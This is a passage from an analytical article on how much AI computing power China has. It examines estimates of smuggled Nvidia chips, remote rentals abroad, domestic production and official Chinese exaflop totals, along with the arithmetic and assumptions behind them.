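smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggling that ever becomes known to journalists or prosecutors. Epoch AI gives it a median of about 25% and sets the accuracy of the reports at about 80%. The middle of its range for Supermicro is three quarters of the alleged amount. For Megaspeed, where it allows anything from none of the missing chips to all 50,000, the middle is half. With those values, and counting all of the smaller cases, the sum is:

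141,000 × 75% + 111,000 × 50% + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e

191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000 H100e

Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Each row of the next table repeats the simple sum with one input changed.

| Change | H100e smuggled through 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 612,000 |
| Detection rate of 10% | 1,530,000 |
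| Detection rate of 60% | 255,000 |
| Detection rate of 80% | 191,000 |
| Only the $510 million of Supermicro servers counts | 366,000 |
| No Supermicro case | 274,000 |
| None of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | 434,000 |
| All of them did | 790,000 |

Raising the assumed detection rate from 10% to 80% lowers the estimate from 1.5 million to 191,000, a range that covers almost all of the published interval. The estimate therefore depends much more on this guess than on the evidence journalists and prosecutors have gathered about particular cases.

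Epoch AI gives the range of the guess as 10% to 80% in the main text, but as 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%, in a note. The model probably uses the narrower range, because 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%.

#### Where the 25% comes from

Epoch AI says that detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced its choice of detection rate. It prefers these comparisons to drug smuggling, where police have to intercept a shipment, because a chip smuggler who is caught once leaves records of earlier deals. That is a good reason to expect a higher rate than for drugs. But tax authorities in some countries can compare known evasion with the results of random audits, while nobody has checked a random sample of exported chips.

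The two fields also differ in how offences are distributed by size. The formula uses the share of smuggled chips that is detected, and a few large schemes can account for most of the chips. If large schemes are easier to notice than small ones, journalists might learn of one scheme in ten and still know about more than half of the chips. Two of the known cases are far larger than the rest. Dividing the chips in known cases by 25% implies that another 460,000 H100e entered China unnoticed, equal to four more schemes the size of the Supermicro one. Schemes that large need billions of dollars, willing suppliers and warehouses, so a detection rate above 25% seems at least as likely as one below it.

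There are also reasons to think the detection rate is low. Grunewald and Fist report that in 2025 BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Exporters also have little reason to look hard for smuggling, because breaking the rules is a crime only if done wilfully. Cases take a long time to surface too. Prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, but they did not charge the men until March 2026. Much of the smuggling in 2025 may therefore still be under investigation, and the detection rate for that year should rise as more indictments appear. Using a single rate for 2024 and 2025 probably makes the 2025 estimate too low relative to 2024.

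#### What one indictment did

Before March 2026, the same calculation would have left out the Supermicro case and given about 274,000 H100e, less than half the later figure. A detection rate is supposed to account for cases that are not yet public, so an analyst already using 25% should not have had to double the total when one came out. Raising the detection rate could offset part of the increase, since the indictment uncovered a large share of the hidden chips, but Epoch AI gives no rule for doing so.

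### Combining the two methods

Every smuggled chip has to leave its lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the diversion and resale methods estimate the same quantity. Adding their results would count everything twice. Epoch AI takes a weighted average instead, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities:

| Method | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
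| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The lower bound of the combined interval is above those of the other two because each simulation run draws one value from each method and averages them. The result is very low only when both draws are low, which rarely happens. A 60:40 weighting of independent draws closely reproduces the published result.

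Averaging the two estimates this way is correct when their errors are unrelated, but here they are partly related. The broker cases of Leslie Zhou, "William" and "Mike" are in the evidence for both. More importantly, the $510 million of Supermicro servers in the indictment went to China in April and May 2025, the same months as the $1 billion of chips in the Financial Times report, which repeatedly mentions Supermicro products. Epoch AI says it can't tell how far they overlap. If much of the $1 billion was Company-1's servers, both methods are counting many of the same shipments, and their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

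If one of the methods is simply wrong, the narrower interval from averaging is not justified, even if the methods' errors are unrelated. An analyst who thinks either method could be right should draw from one or the other in each run instead of averaging. With the published medians and intervals, this gives a median of about 600,000 H100e and an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. The median is nearly the same as with averaging, but the low end is about a third lower.

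The list of diversion cases may also count some chips twice. Li Ming, whose case Epoch AI lists separately, reportedly took part in Megaspeed's business decisions, so some of his 5,600 chips may be among Megaspeed's missing ones. Any overlap would change the total by only a few per cent.

Epoch AI compares its result with a combination of the CNAS estimate for 2024 and one for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, who used the CNAS figure as his starting point. (The two years don't add up exactly, because medians of lopsided ranges don't.)

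| Median estimate | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher in number of chips but 47% higher in computing capacity, so about half of the difference in capacity comes from the kinds of chips it assumes. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed 67% and a larger share of older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells, each equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report both support a large share of Blackwells, so Epoch AI has the better evidence on this point. The three estimates of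 the number of chips are not fully independent, because Zakaria and Epoch AI both drew on Grunewald and Fist's count of dealers.

### Smuggling in 2026

Nobody has published an estimate for 2026 as detailed as Epoch AI's for 2024 and 2025. Early in 2026, Grunewald expected smuggled chips and illegally made Ascends to add only about 120,000 H100e in total, a quarter of Epoch AI's median for smuggling in 2025. He assumed licensed H200s would weaken the incentive to smuggle, but few are known to have reached the mainland, so the incentive stayed stronger than he expected.

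Enforcement also became stricter. The arrests and Megaspeed's listing closed some of the largest known channels, and Epoch AI thought such disruption might reduce the flow. But new cases kept appearing. Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities arrested the chief executive of another technology company in California over $300 million of Nvidia servers bound for China, and that Taiwan indicted nine people for smuggling B300s. At $34,000 a chip, the California case would come to about 9,000 chips.

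The mainland price of H200 servers tripled, which could mean that smugglers were bringing in fewer chips or that buyers wanted many more.

### Nvidia's denials and its chief executive's testimony

For years Nvidia said it had no evidence of smuggling. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, according to *Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing*. The letter argues that this denial is less believable because Nvidia had described its equipment as hard to hide or transport. Nvidia also argued that smuggling did not pay. According to Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, Nvidia told researchers that illicit trade would burden its business, and it says that smuggled servers get no official support or software updates.

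After the Supermicro indictment, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's remarks about smuggling had misled officials and influenced their decision to license chip sales to China (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers who sell to others, and said the smuggling happened among "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times).

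Huang testified that he first suspected diversion "around 2025", though he also said he had learned of the Megaspeed investigation sometime in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. The New York Times and The Information had described the trade in detail in August 2024. Nvidia's staff had reason to know about one of those deals, because "William" told The Information that his $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. The inspectors may have seen servers in a Malaysian data centre, in space rented to pass the inspection, and found nothing wrong.

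The testimony hardly affects the estimates, because Epoch AI and CNAS already assumed that smuggling was widespread and Huang gave no number. The earlier denials were also poor evidence, since a company that sells to server makers can truthfully say it has seen no diversion if it never looked for any. Nvidia's inspection reports and serial-number records would be far more useful to an estimator than the testimony or the denials.

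### Replacing the guesses with records

Grunewald and Fist proposed that BIS require companies to report where controlled chips go. Their draft rule covers changes of owner or location that involve a foreign company or place, once they total more than 100 chips in three months. The previous owner would have until the end of the following month to send BIS each chip's serial number, new owner and new address, and would also have to report lost chips. They argue that BIS could do this with its existing powers and budget.

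With such a register, an investigator could see at once who last had a missing chip. An estimator could also stop guessing the detection rate, because BIS could pick chips from the register at random and check that they are where the register says. CNAS worked out in 2023 how many checks this would take:

number of checks = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N ÷ S)

S is the number of chips on the register, N is the number of smuggled chips that inspectors want to be able to detect, and p is the confidence they want. If S is one million, N is 10,000 and p is 90%, inspectors need to check 229 chips picked at random. Each has a 99% chance of not being smuggled, so the chance that the sample contains no smuggled chips is about 10%.

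The same approach could measure smuggling as well as detect it. Suppose the register held the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by late 2025, and smugglers had taken 466,000 of them, Epoch AI's median estimate. About 1,600 random checks would then find around 107 chips missing, giving an estimate of the smuggled total with a 90% interval of about 390,000 to 540,000 chips. Epoch AI's own interval is 211,000 to 1.1 million. At the CNAS estimate of roughly $200 each, the checks would cost about $320,000, plus around $11 million a year in staff and other fixed costs.

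A missing chip may have broken or gone to a lawful buyer who did not report it, so inspectors would have to follow up each one. Smugglers could also stay under the threshold by using many shell companies, each buying 96 chips a quarter, or 384 a year. Moving 100,000 chips a year this way would take about 260 companies. Each would cost only a few thousand dollars to set up but would need a seller willing to supply it.

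The dummy servers in the Supermicro case would fool an inspector who reads only labels. To address this, the draft rule calls for each device's most tamper-resistant identifier. CNAS also suggested having owners mail the chosen chips to a US office on short notice, where staff would plug them in and read the identifier electronically. A smuggler with 50,000 chips in China could not reliably produce the right one in time.

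A register started now would not show what smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025 unless Nvidia and the server makers also handed over their old sales records. Congress was still considering bills on chip exports in December 2026, including the bipartisan Chip Security Act (The Korea Times).

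## The 2.8 million estimate of China's total, from chips and from workloads

Without a register of that kind, analysts have to build a national total from separate estimates. In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two totals on consecutive days. Aqib Zakaria counted chips, while his colleague Nick Corvino calculated how many chips it would take to do the work of Chinese AI services. They compared notes only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

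### Adding up the chips

Zakaria added four items:

| Item | H100e | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

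The total's interval runs almost exactly from the sum of the four lower ends (1.75 million) to the sum of the four upper ends (4.8 million). Adding the ends this way assumes that the four estimates are all too high or all too low. If their errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the interval would shrink to roughly 2.2 to 4.1 million. The wider interval is still safer to quote, because the range for remote access is probably too narrow. Zakaria is confident that the total is right within an order of magnitude, but would be "shocked" if it were much more accurate than that.

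The three items inside China total about 1.8 million H100e, and later evidence changes that total little. Replacing the smuggling figure with Epoch AI's 660,000 adds about 210,000. If Bloomberg's sources were right that Huawei made only about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, and the rest of its dies went into 910Bs, the domestic item falls by about 160,000. Company reports directly show the output of the smaller listed companies but not of Huawei, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic item, so Zakaria's claim that domestic output can be read directly from them is only partly true.

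### Chinese makers other than Huawei

Besides Huawei, ChinaTalk counts nine Chinese designers:

| Maker | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,030 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,560 | 0.17 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
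| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,075 | 0.24 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | 0.15 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,304 | 0.19 |
| All nine | 1,195,000 | about 204,000 | 0.17 |
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | about 701,000 | 0.56 |

The nine companies produced almost half of the Chinese-made chips but accounted for only 22.5% of the domestic computing capacity and about 7% of ChinaTalk's grand total. Counting chips therefore overstates their share of domestic computing capacity by more than a factor of two.

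Subtracting Huawei's cards from IDC's count for 2025 leaves about 838,000 for the other Chinese makers. As a rough check, that would be 70% of ChinaTalk's all-time count for the nine, a plausible share for companies that were growing so quickly.

T-Head matters most among the nine, but its shipments are poorly documented because it belongs to Alibaba and does not report them itself. ChinaTalk's conversion rate for T-Head's chips is exactly 0.15, the same as the H20's, and looks like an assumption. If the chips were twice as fast as that rate implies, the estimate for domestic chips would grow by 70,500 H100e, or 8%. Several of the smaller counts stop around June 2025, and ChinaTalk leaves out two makers, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have shipped at least 10,000 chips each but publish no usable specifications. Doubling the sales of the five smallest makers in the table would add only about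 37,000 H100e.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The largest item, clusters abroad meant for Chinese users, also has the least evidence behind it. Zakaria estimated it with a Monte Carlo simulation. The biggest input is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. Zakaria added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and a tighter range where the number of chips is confirmed, as for the Chinese company INF Tech. For data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, he used tender documents and press reports. He then multiplied by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals.

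That factor plays the same role as the detection rate in smuggling estimates, and it is just as hard to check. Cloud companies don't publish who their customers are. Zakaria asked all four major American providers what share of their capacity serves companies based in China, and none would say. He thinks the least is known about "neoclouds", smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and he has heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing them for capacity.

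He calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties", yet the top of his interval for it is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggling. Another estimate gives a much wider range. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, worked down from the world's stock to find the most that Chinese companies could be renting:

20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025

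less sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips: about 16 million

less capacity set aside for American AI labs: about 11 million

less part of a mixed group of other buyers: about 9 million

Chinese companies would be renting 9 million H100e only if nobody else rented any of that capacity, so this is an upper limit, not a plausible value. For the lower bound, King added up the rentals journalists have reported, which came to 670,000 H100e. King thinks the true figure is probably near that if the reports are accurate.

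ChinaTalk's median is about 1.5 times King's lower bound. If both are right, reporters already know of roughly two-thirds of what Chinese companies rent. That is far above the 25% that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling, but renting was legal, so companies had no reason to hide it. The lower bound could also be too high, because reports often give the planned size of a cluster, and some of its chips may not have been running at the end of 2025.

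Single deals are small compared with these totals. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider. At 2.5 H100s per B200, that is 37,500 H100e, and reaching ChinaTalk's figure would take 27 such deals. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts, so counting contracts would include chips not yet installed.

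It can even be unclear whether a chip is rented. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed and took its Malaysian business as collateral, so an estimator could reasonably count the chips in that business as Alibaba's own. Some Chinese companies also rent banned chips inside China. According to financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents Nvidia servers from a drone distributor there, though Moonshot disputes the documents. Those servers should be counted with smuggled chips, and counting them as rentals too would count them twice.

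Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on chips abroad because of latency, the delay in sending data between countries. A reader objected that latency should be no barrier to training. The reader is probably right, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the engineers in China only send instructions and collect results. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The reader suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. Zakaria agreed that they matter but still thinks latency does too.

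### The rule on remote access

Before November 2026, American controls covered where a chip was shipped but not who used it, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

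The November rule requires a licence once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. Tencent's Japanese deal is some fifty times that size. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how BIS tried to prevent obvious ways around the limit. Data centres that share computing resources or workloads count as one site, and access through an intermediary counts too. If a foreign data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold with chips it already has, it needs a licence for those chips too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies.

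Splitting rentals into small pieces would not save much of the total. If the limit applies to all of a site's Chinese customers together, they would need more than 1,300 unlinked data centres to rent a million H100e without a licence. Two other routes look easier:

- Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that people see online, are exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An inspector can't tell from the hardware whether a rented chip is ranking videos or training a chatbot.
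- The licence requirement attaches to exporting, re-exporting or transferring hardware, and National Law Review describes it as reaching foreign data centres. Chips that never leave the United States may therefore fall outside it, and Chinese companies could try to rent more of them.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law to control remote access. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the text.

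AFP reported in The Straits Times in December that the new US restrictions had largely cut off Chinese labs' access to newer and more powerful chips, but that was early to say, since the grace period for existing data centres ran until February. Separately, Nvidia told data-centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The US restrictions are much stricter than this condition, which would still let an operator with 100,000 chips rent 49,000 to Chinese companies.

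If BIS refused every licence and operators complied, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e, though no chips would leave China. The rule may also improve the evidence. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and treats a refusal to provide them as a warning sign. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. With both sets of records, officials could replace most of Zakaria's ranges with counts, at least for Malaysia.

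### Working back from the workload

Corvino estimated how many H100s would have to run around the clock to handle each kind of inference that Chinese AI systems do, and his categories add up to 237,000. The largest is business use of AI models through programming interfaces, at 50,000. Recommendation systems take 30,000. Surveillance, military-related and industrial systems take another 45,000, the estimate he trusts least. He also counted foreigners' use of Chinese services such as DeepSeek.

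For business use he began with an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. He took every organisation at its minimum and assumed that an H100 handles 0.8 million tokens an hour:

200 × 1 trillion + 9,000 × 10 billion = 290 trillion tokens a year

290 trillion ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 41,000 H100e

He then allowed for OpenAI's competitors and other uses, based largely on his impression of how well each company is doing. That implies about 125,000 H100e for the United States, and he put China at 40% of that. He thinks the Chinese figure could be from 20,000 to 70,000.

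The assumed speed of 0.8 million tokens an hour is a weak point. SemiAnalysis's two measurements on a Blackwell system, which differed only in software, come to roughly 2.8 million and 13 million tokens an hour per H100e. Real services run below test speeds, but at either measured rate Chinese business use would need far fewer chips. Corvino also doesn't seem to use one rate throughout. He estimates that 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need only 1,000 H100e, but at 0.8 million tokens an hour they would need about 15,600.

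Training needs a different calculation because a training cluster runs for weeks and then stops. Corvino took the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised them by half, on the view that Chinese labs have reasons to understate what they use. He then estimated how many training runs of various sizes take place in a year at five large labs, ten medium ones and five state or military-related organisations, and allowed for video, image and self-driving models as well as experiments. The total is about 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 71 times the adjusted V3 figure. He assumed that training clusters are active four months a year and busy 80% of that time, which gives 2,336 hours per chip:

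298,000,000 ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e for training

To get from work to chips, Corvino made two more adjustments. He assumed that inference chips in service are busy 55% of the time, because demand drops at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. He also assumed that only 20% of the chips China has are in use at any moment:

237,000 ÷ 55% ≈ 431,000 H100e in service for inference

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 559,000 H100e in service altogether

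559,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

Because of the two divisions, each H100e of extra inference work adds about nine to the total. Using the slower rate for casual users would add about 130,000 H100e. The total depends even more on the 20%, which Corvino says comes from conversations and the range others commonly propose. At 10% the total is 5.6 million, and at 30% it is 1.9 million.

### Whether idle chips are counted twice

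ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are running at a given moment, so the number to divide by 20% is the number of chips running at that moment. The 559,000 is larger than that. It already includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle most of the year, so dividing it by 20% counts the same idle time twice.

The corrected calculation below is not ChinaTalk's. It spreads the training hours evenly over the year and adds them to the inference that is running:

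298,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 34,000 H100e

237,000 + 34,000 = 271,000 H100e running on average

271,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 1.4 million H100e

| Share of all chips in use | ChinaTalk's method | Without counting idle time twice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 15% | 3.7 million | 1.8 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 25% | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

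If China did have 2.8 million H100e and Corvino's workload estimates are right, less than 10% of its computing capacity was in use at any moment, just below the bottom of his range for that share.

ChinaTalk could defend its figure by reading the 20% as the share of chips that have been put into service. The arithmetic would then work, but 2.2 million H100e would be in transit, in boxes or in reserve. That is hard to believe when people risk prison to smuggle these chips. Some chips were certainly waiting to enter service, because China was buying quickly. About 1 million of the 1.8 million H100e inside the country were made or imported in 2025. If every chip took six months to enter service, about half a million would have been waiting at the end of the year, less than 30% of the stock. On that assumption, Corvino's workloads would need a fleet of only about 800,000 H100e.

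### How much the agreement proves

The agreement between the two totals is weak evidence that they are correct, even though there is no reason to doubt that Zakaria and Corvino worked independently. Corvino's method gives anything from 1.9 to 5.6 million across the range he considers plausible for one guessed percentage. He chose 20%, but 15% or 25% would have been just as reasonable and would have given 3.7 or 2.2 million, neither of which would have been considered a match.

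The totals don't quite measure the same thing, either. Corvino's 20% refers to chips that China has bought, whereas more than a third of Zakaria's 2.8 million are chips that Chinese companies rent. Without the rented chips, the supply count is 1.8 million, which is fairly close to the corrected workload result of 1.4 million. But the ranges are so wide that the two counts would appear to agree under several different definitions.

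Workloads also respond to supply. When chips are scarce, companies raise prices, limit users and switch to smaller models, and when chips are plentiful, they find more uses for them. In ChinaTalk's projections for the end of 2026, Corvino's method gives a Chinese fleet of about 11 million H100e if inference grows fivefold, as he says it has been growing worldwide. China would have to gain more than 8 million H100e in a year, over nine times Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei's 2026 output. If the work did grow that fast, Chinese companies would have to keep their chips much busier or run their models with much less computation, so the method can't treat 20% as fixed.

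Workloads can set a minimum for China's total but not a maximum, because they don't account for unused chips. China needs at least the 271,000 H100e that are running, and more in practice to cover peaks. But legal imports and Huawei's chips alone exceed a million, so this minimum doesn't rule out any total that anyone was proposing.

### Five per cent of the world's computing, or fourteen

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's total, set against Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million H100e, comes to 14%. (ChinaTalk says "about an eighth", but it is closer to a seventh.) The two figures hardly conflict, because Epoch AI includes less. It counts Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese customers bought through official channels, and Huawei's chips. It left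 out smuggled chips and, as Epoch AI explains, assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. ChinaTalk's items can be added up in the same order:

| What is included | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese makers | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

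The top row is close to Epoch AI's figure partly because ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch AI. The percentages are less certain than they look because the world total is also an estimate. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, nearly as much as it attributed to China at the time. Epoch AI added a separate category for smuggled chips on 30 April.

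China is far behind the largest American companies under any of these definitions. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has about 5 million H100e, slightly more than the top of ChinaTalk's interval for the whole of China.

In November 2026 Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". On ChinaTalk's numbers they make up 52%. With King's 670,000 for remote access and Epoch AI's 660,000 for smuggling, the share is 49%. Grunewald's estimate therefore fits the earlier ones, but it has the same weak inputs, and what it means depends on whether chips that Chinese companies don't own count as China's compute. The share is more useful to American officials than the total, because it measures how much of China's capacity depends on routes they are trying to close.

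The most recent national figure comes from a tool Epoch AI released in October 2026, which estimates each country's share from customs records and domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in China, including what China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. These shares are by location, so the comparable ChinaTalk figure is its 9% for chips inside China.

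Converting the 10% into chips is harder because the world total has been growing so quickly. Ten percent of the 20 million H100e of late 2025 is 2 million. But Epoch AI also finds that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the world total would have reached roughly 40 million by the end of September 2026, and 10% of it would be 4 million. To reach that, China would have had to add 2.2 million to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million in nine months. Three quarters of Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei would supply about 660,000, and the H200s reported to be in Hong Kong would supply another 600,000 if customs data place them in China. The other 900,000 or so would have to come from smaller Chinese makers, smuggling and anything ChinaTalk missed in earlier years. That is possible, but about 2 million is much easier to reconcile with the known sources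 of chips.

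## China's own published computing totals

The Chinese government also publishes a national total for what it calls "intelligent computing power" (智能算力), measured in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, which takes about 1,000 H100s if the numbers are 16 bits long. A speech on the website of the National Data Administration, the government's data agency, put the total at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025.

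The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) publishes its own total. Vice Minister Zhang Yunming said at a press conference on 21 April 2026 that intelligent computing capacity had reached 1,882 exaflops by the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

### Three answers from one number

To convert such a total into H100-equivalents, an analyst divides it by the H100's speed in the same number format. At 16 bits:

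1,590 exaflops = 1,590,000,000 trillion operations per second

1,590,000,000 ÷ 989 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The H100 is about 15 times slower at 32-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit because its matrix circuits are built for low-precision numbers. The same computing total would therefore represent far more chips if it counted 32-bit operations rather than 16-bit ones.

| Length of the numbers | H100 speed, trillion operations per second | H100e in 1,590 exaflops | H100e in 1,882 exaflops |
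|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1,979 | 0.80 million | 0.95 million |
| 16 bits | 989 | 1.61 million | 1.90 million |
| 32 bits | 67 | 23.7 million | 28.1 million |

The official definition supports the middle row. The NDA published its full *Digital China Development Report (2025)* on 8 June 2026. Gao (2026), *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, quotes the report's figure as "159万PFlops(FP16)", meaning 1.59 million petaflops in 16-bit floating-point numbers. Local governments use the same convention. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）* sets targets for general computing in 32-bit operations, intelligent computing in 16-bit and supercomputing in 64-bit.

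The evidence that the ministry's 1,882 is a 16-bit total is less direct. *一季度数字产业收入增长12.9%* (Liu, 2026) repeats the figure without giving its format, but *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels an earlier total in the ministry's series as 16-bit. The 1,882 is also 18% above the NDA's figure for three months earlier, a plausible increase if both agencies use the same format.

The 32-bit reading also fails because it implies 24 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world. Spending in Guizhou, a south-western province with many large data centres, is another reason to reject it. China Daily (2026) reports that Guizhou's capacity nearly tripled in 2025 to over 150 exaflops, so the province added about 100, and that investment in computing facilities there exceeded 22 billion yuan ($3.14 billion).

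16-bit: $3,140,000,000 ÷ 101,000 H100e ≈ $31,000 each

32-bit: $3,140,000,000 ÷ 1,490,000 H100e ≈ $2,100 each

Nobody can buy and install an H100's worth of computing for $2,100, whereas $31,000 is an ordinary price for a chip and its share of a server. This check is rough because tenants may have paid for servers that the investment figure leaves out. It also doesn't show whether the published total counts 16-bit or 8-bit operations, and the 8-bit reading would give a price of about $62,000.

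### The jump at the start of 2025

The official totals show an absurd jump in early 2025. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites the ministry's figures for the end of 2024 as 280 exaflops of total computing power, including 90 exaflops of intelligent computing. The Digital China Summit (2025) gives the ministry's figure for the first quarter of 2025 as 748 exaflops of intelligent computing alone. That increase would mean China had installed seven times as many AI chips in three months as in all the years before, which did not happen.

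The most likely explanation for the roughly eightfold jump in the ministry's total is a switch from counting 32-bit operations to counting 16-bit ones. In a 2022 glossary, the Beijing Municipal Government defined a data centre's computing power in 32-bit operations. Counting 16-bit operations instead multiplies the figure for an H100 by about 15 and the figures for many other chips by less, so a factor of eight across all chips is plausible. The research firm IDC, which publishes a separate series with the server maker Inspur, already put China at 725.3 exaflops for 2024, according to Gu (2025). That is eight times the ministry's figure for the same date and 3% below its next one. Wider coverage may also have contributed, because the government was carrying out a new national count at the time.

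According to the Digital China Summit's page, the 748 exaflops were 35% of the country's total, which would put the total above 2,100, compared with 280 a quarter earlier. A 2023 action plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set 35% as the target share for 2025. The page probably combines a percentage from the old series with a number from the new one.

### The newspaper's range of 120 to 230 exaflops

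The South China Morning Post compared the official total of 1,882 exaflops with the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its article, which ran in The Star as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), found the official total more than 6,000 times larger than the Chinese computing power on the list, which implies that the listed machines total about 0.3 exaflops. The newspaper warned that the two measures are not directly comparable because the Top500 uses 64-bit numbers. By that standard, it estimated, the official total would be roughly 120 to 230 exaflops.

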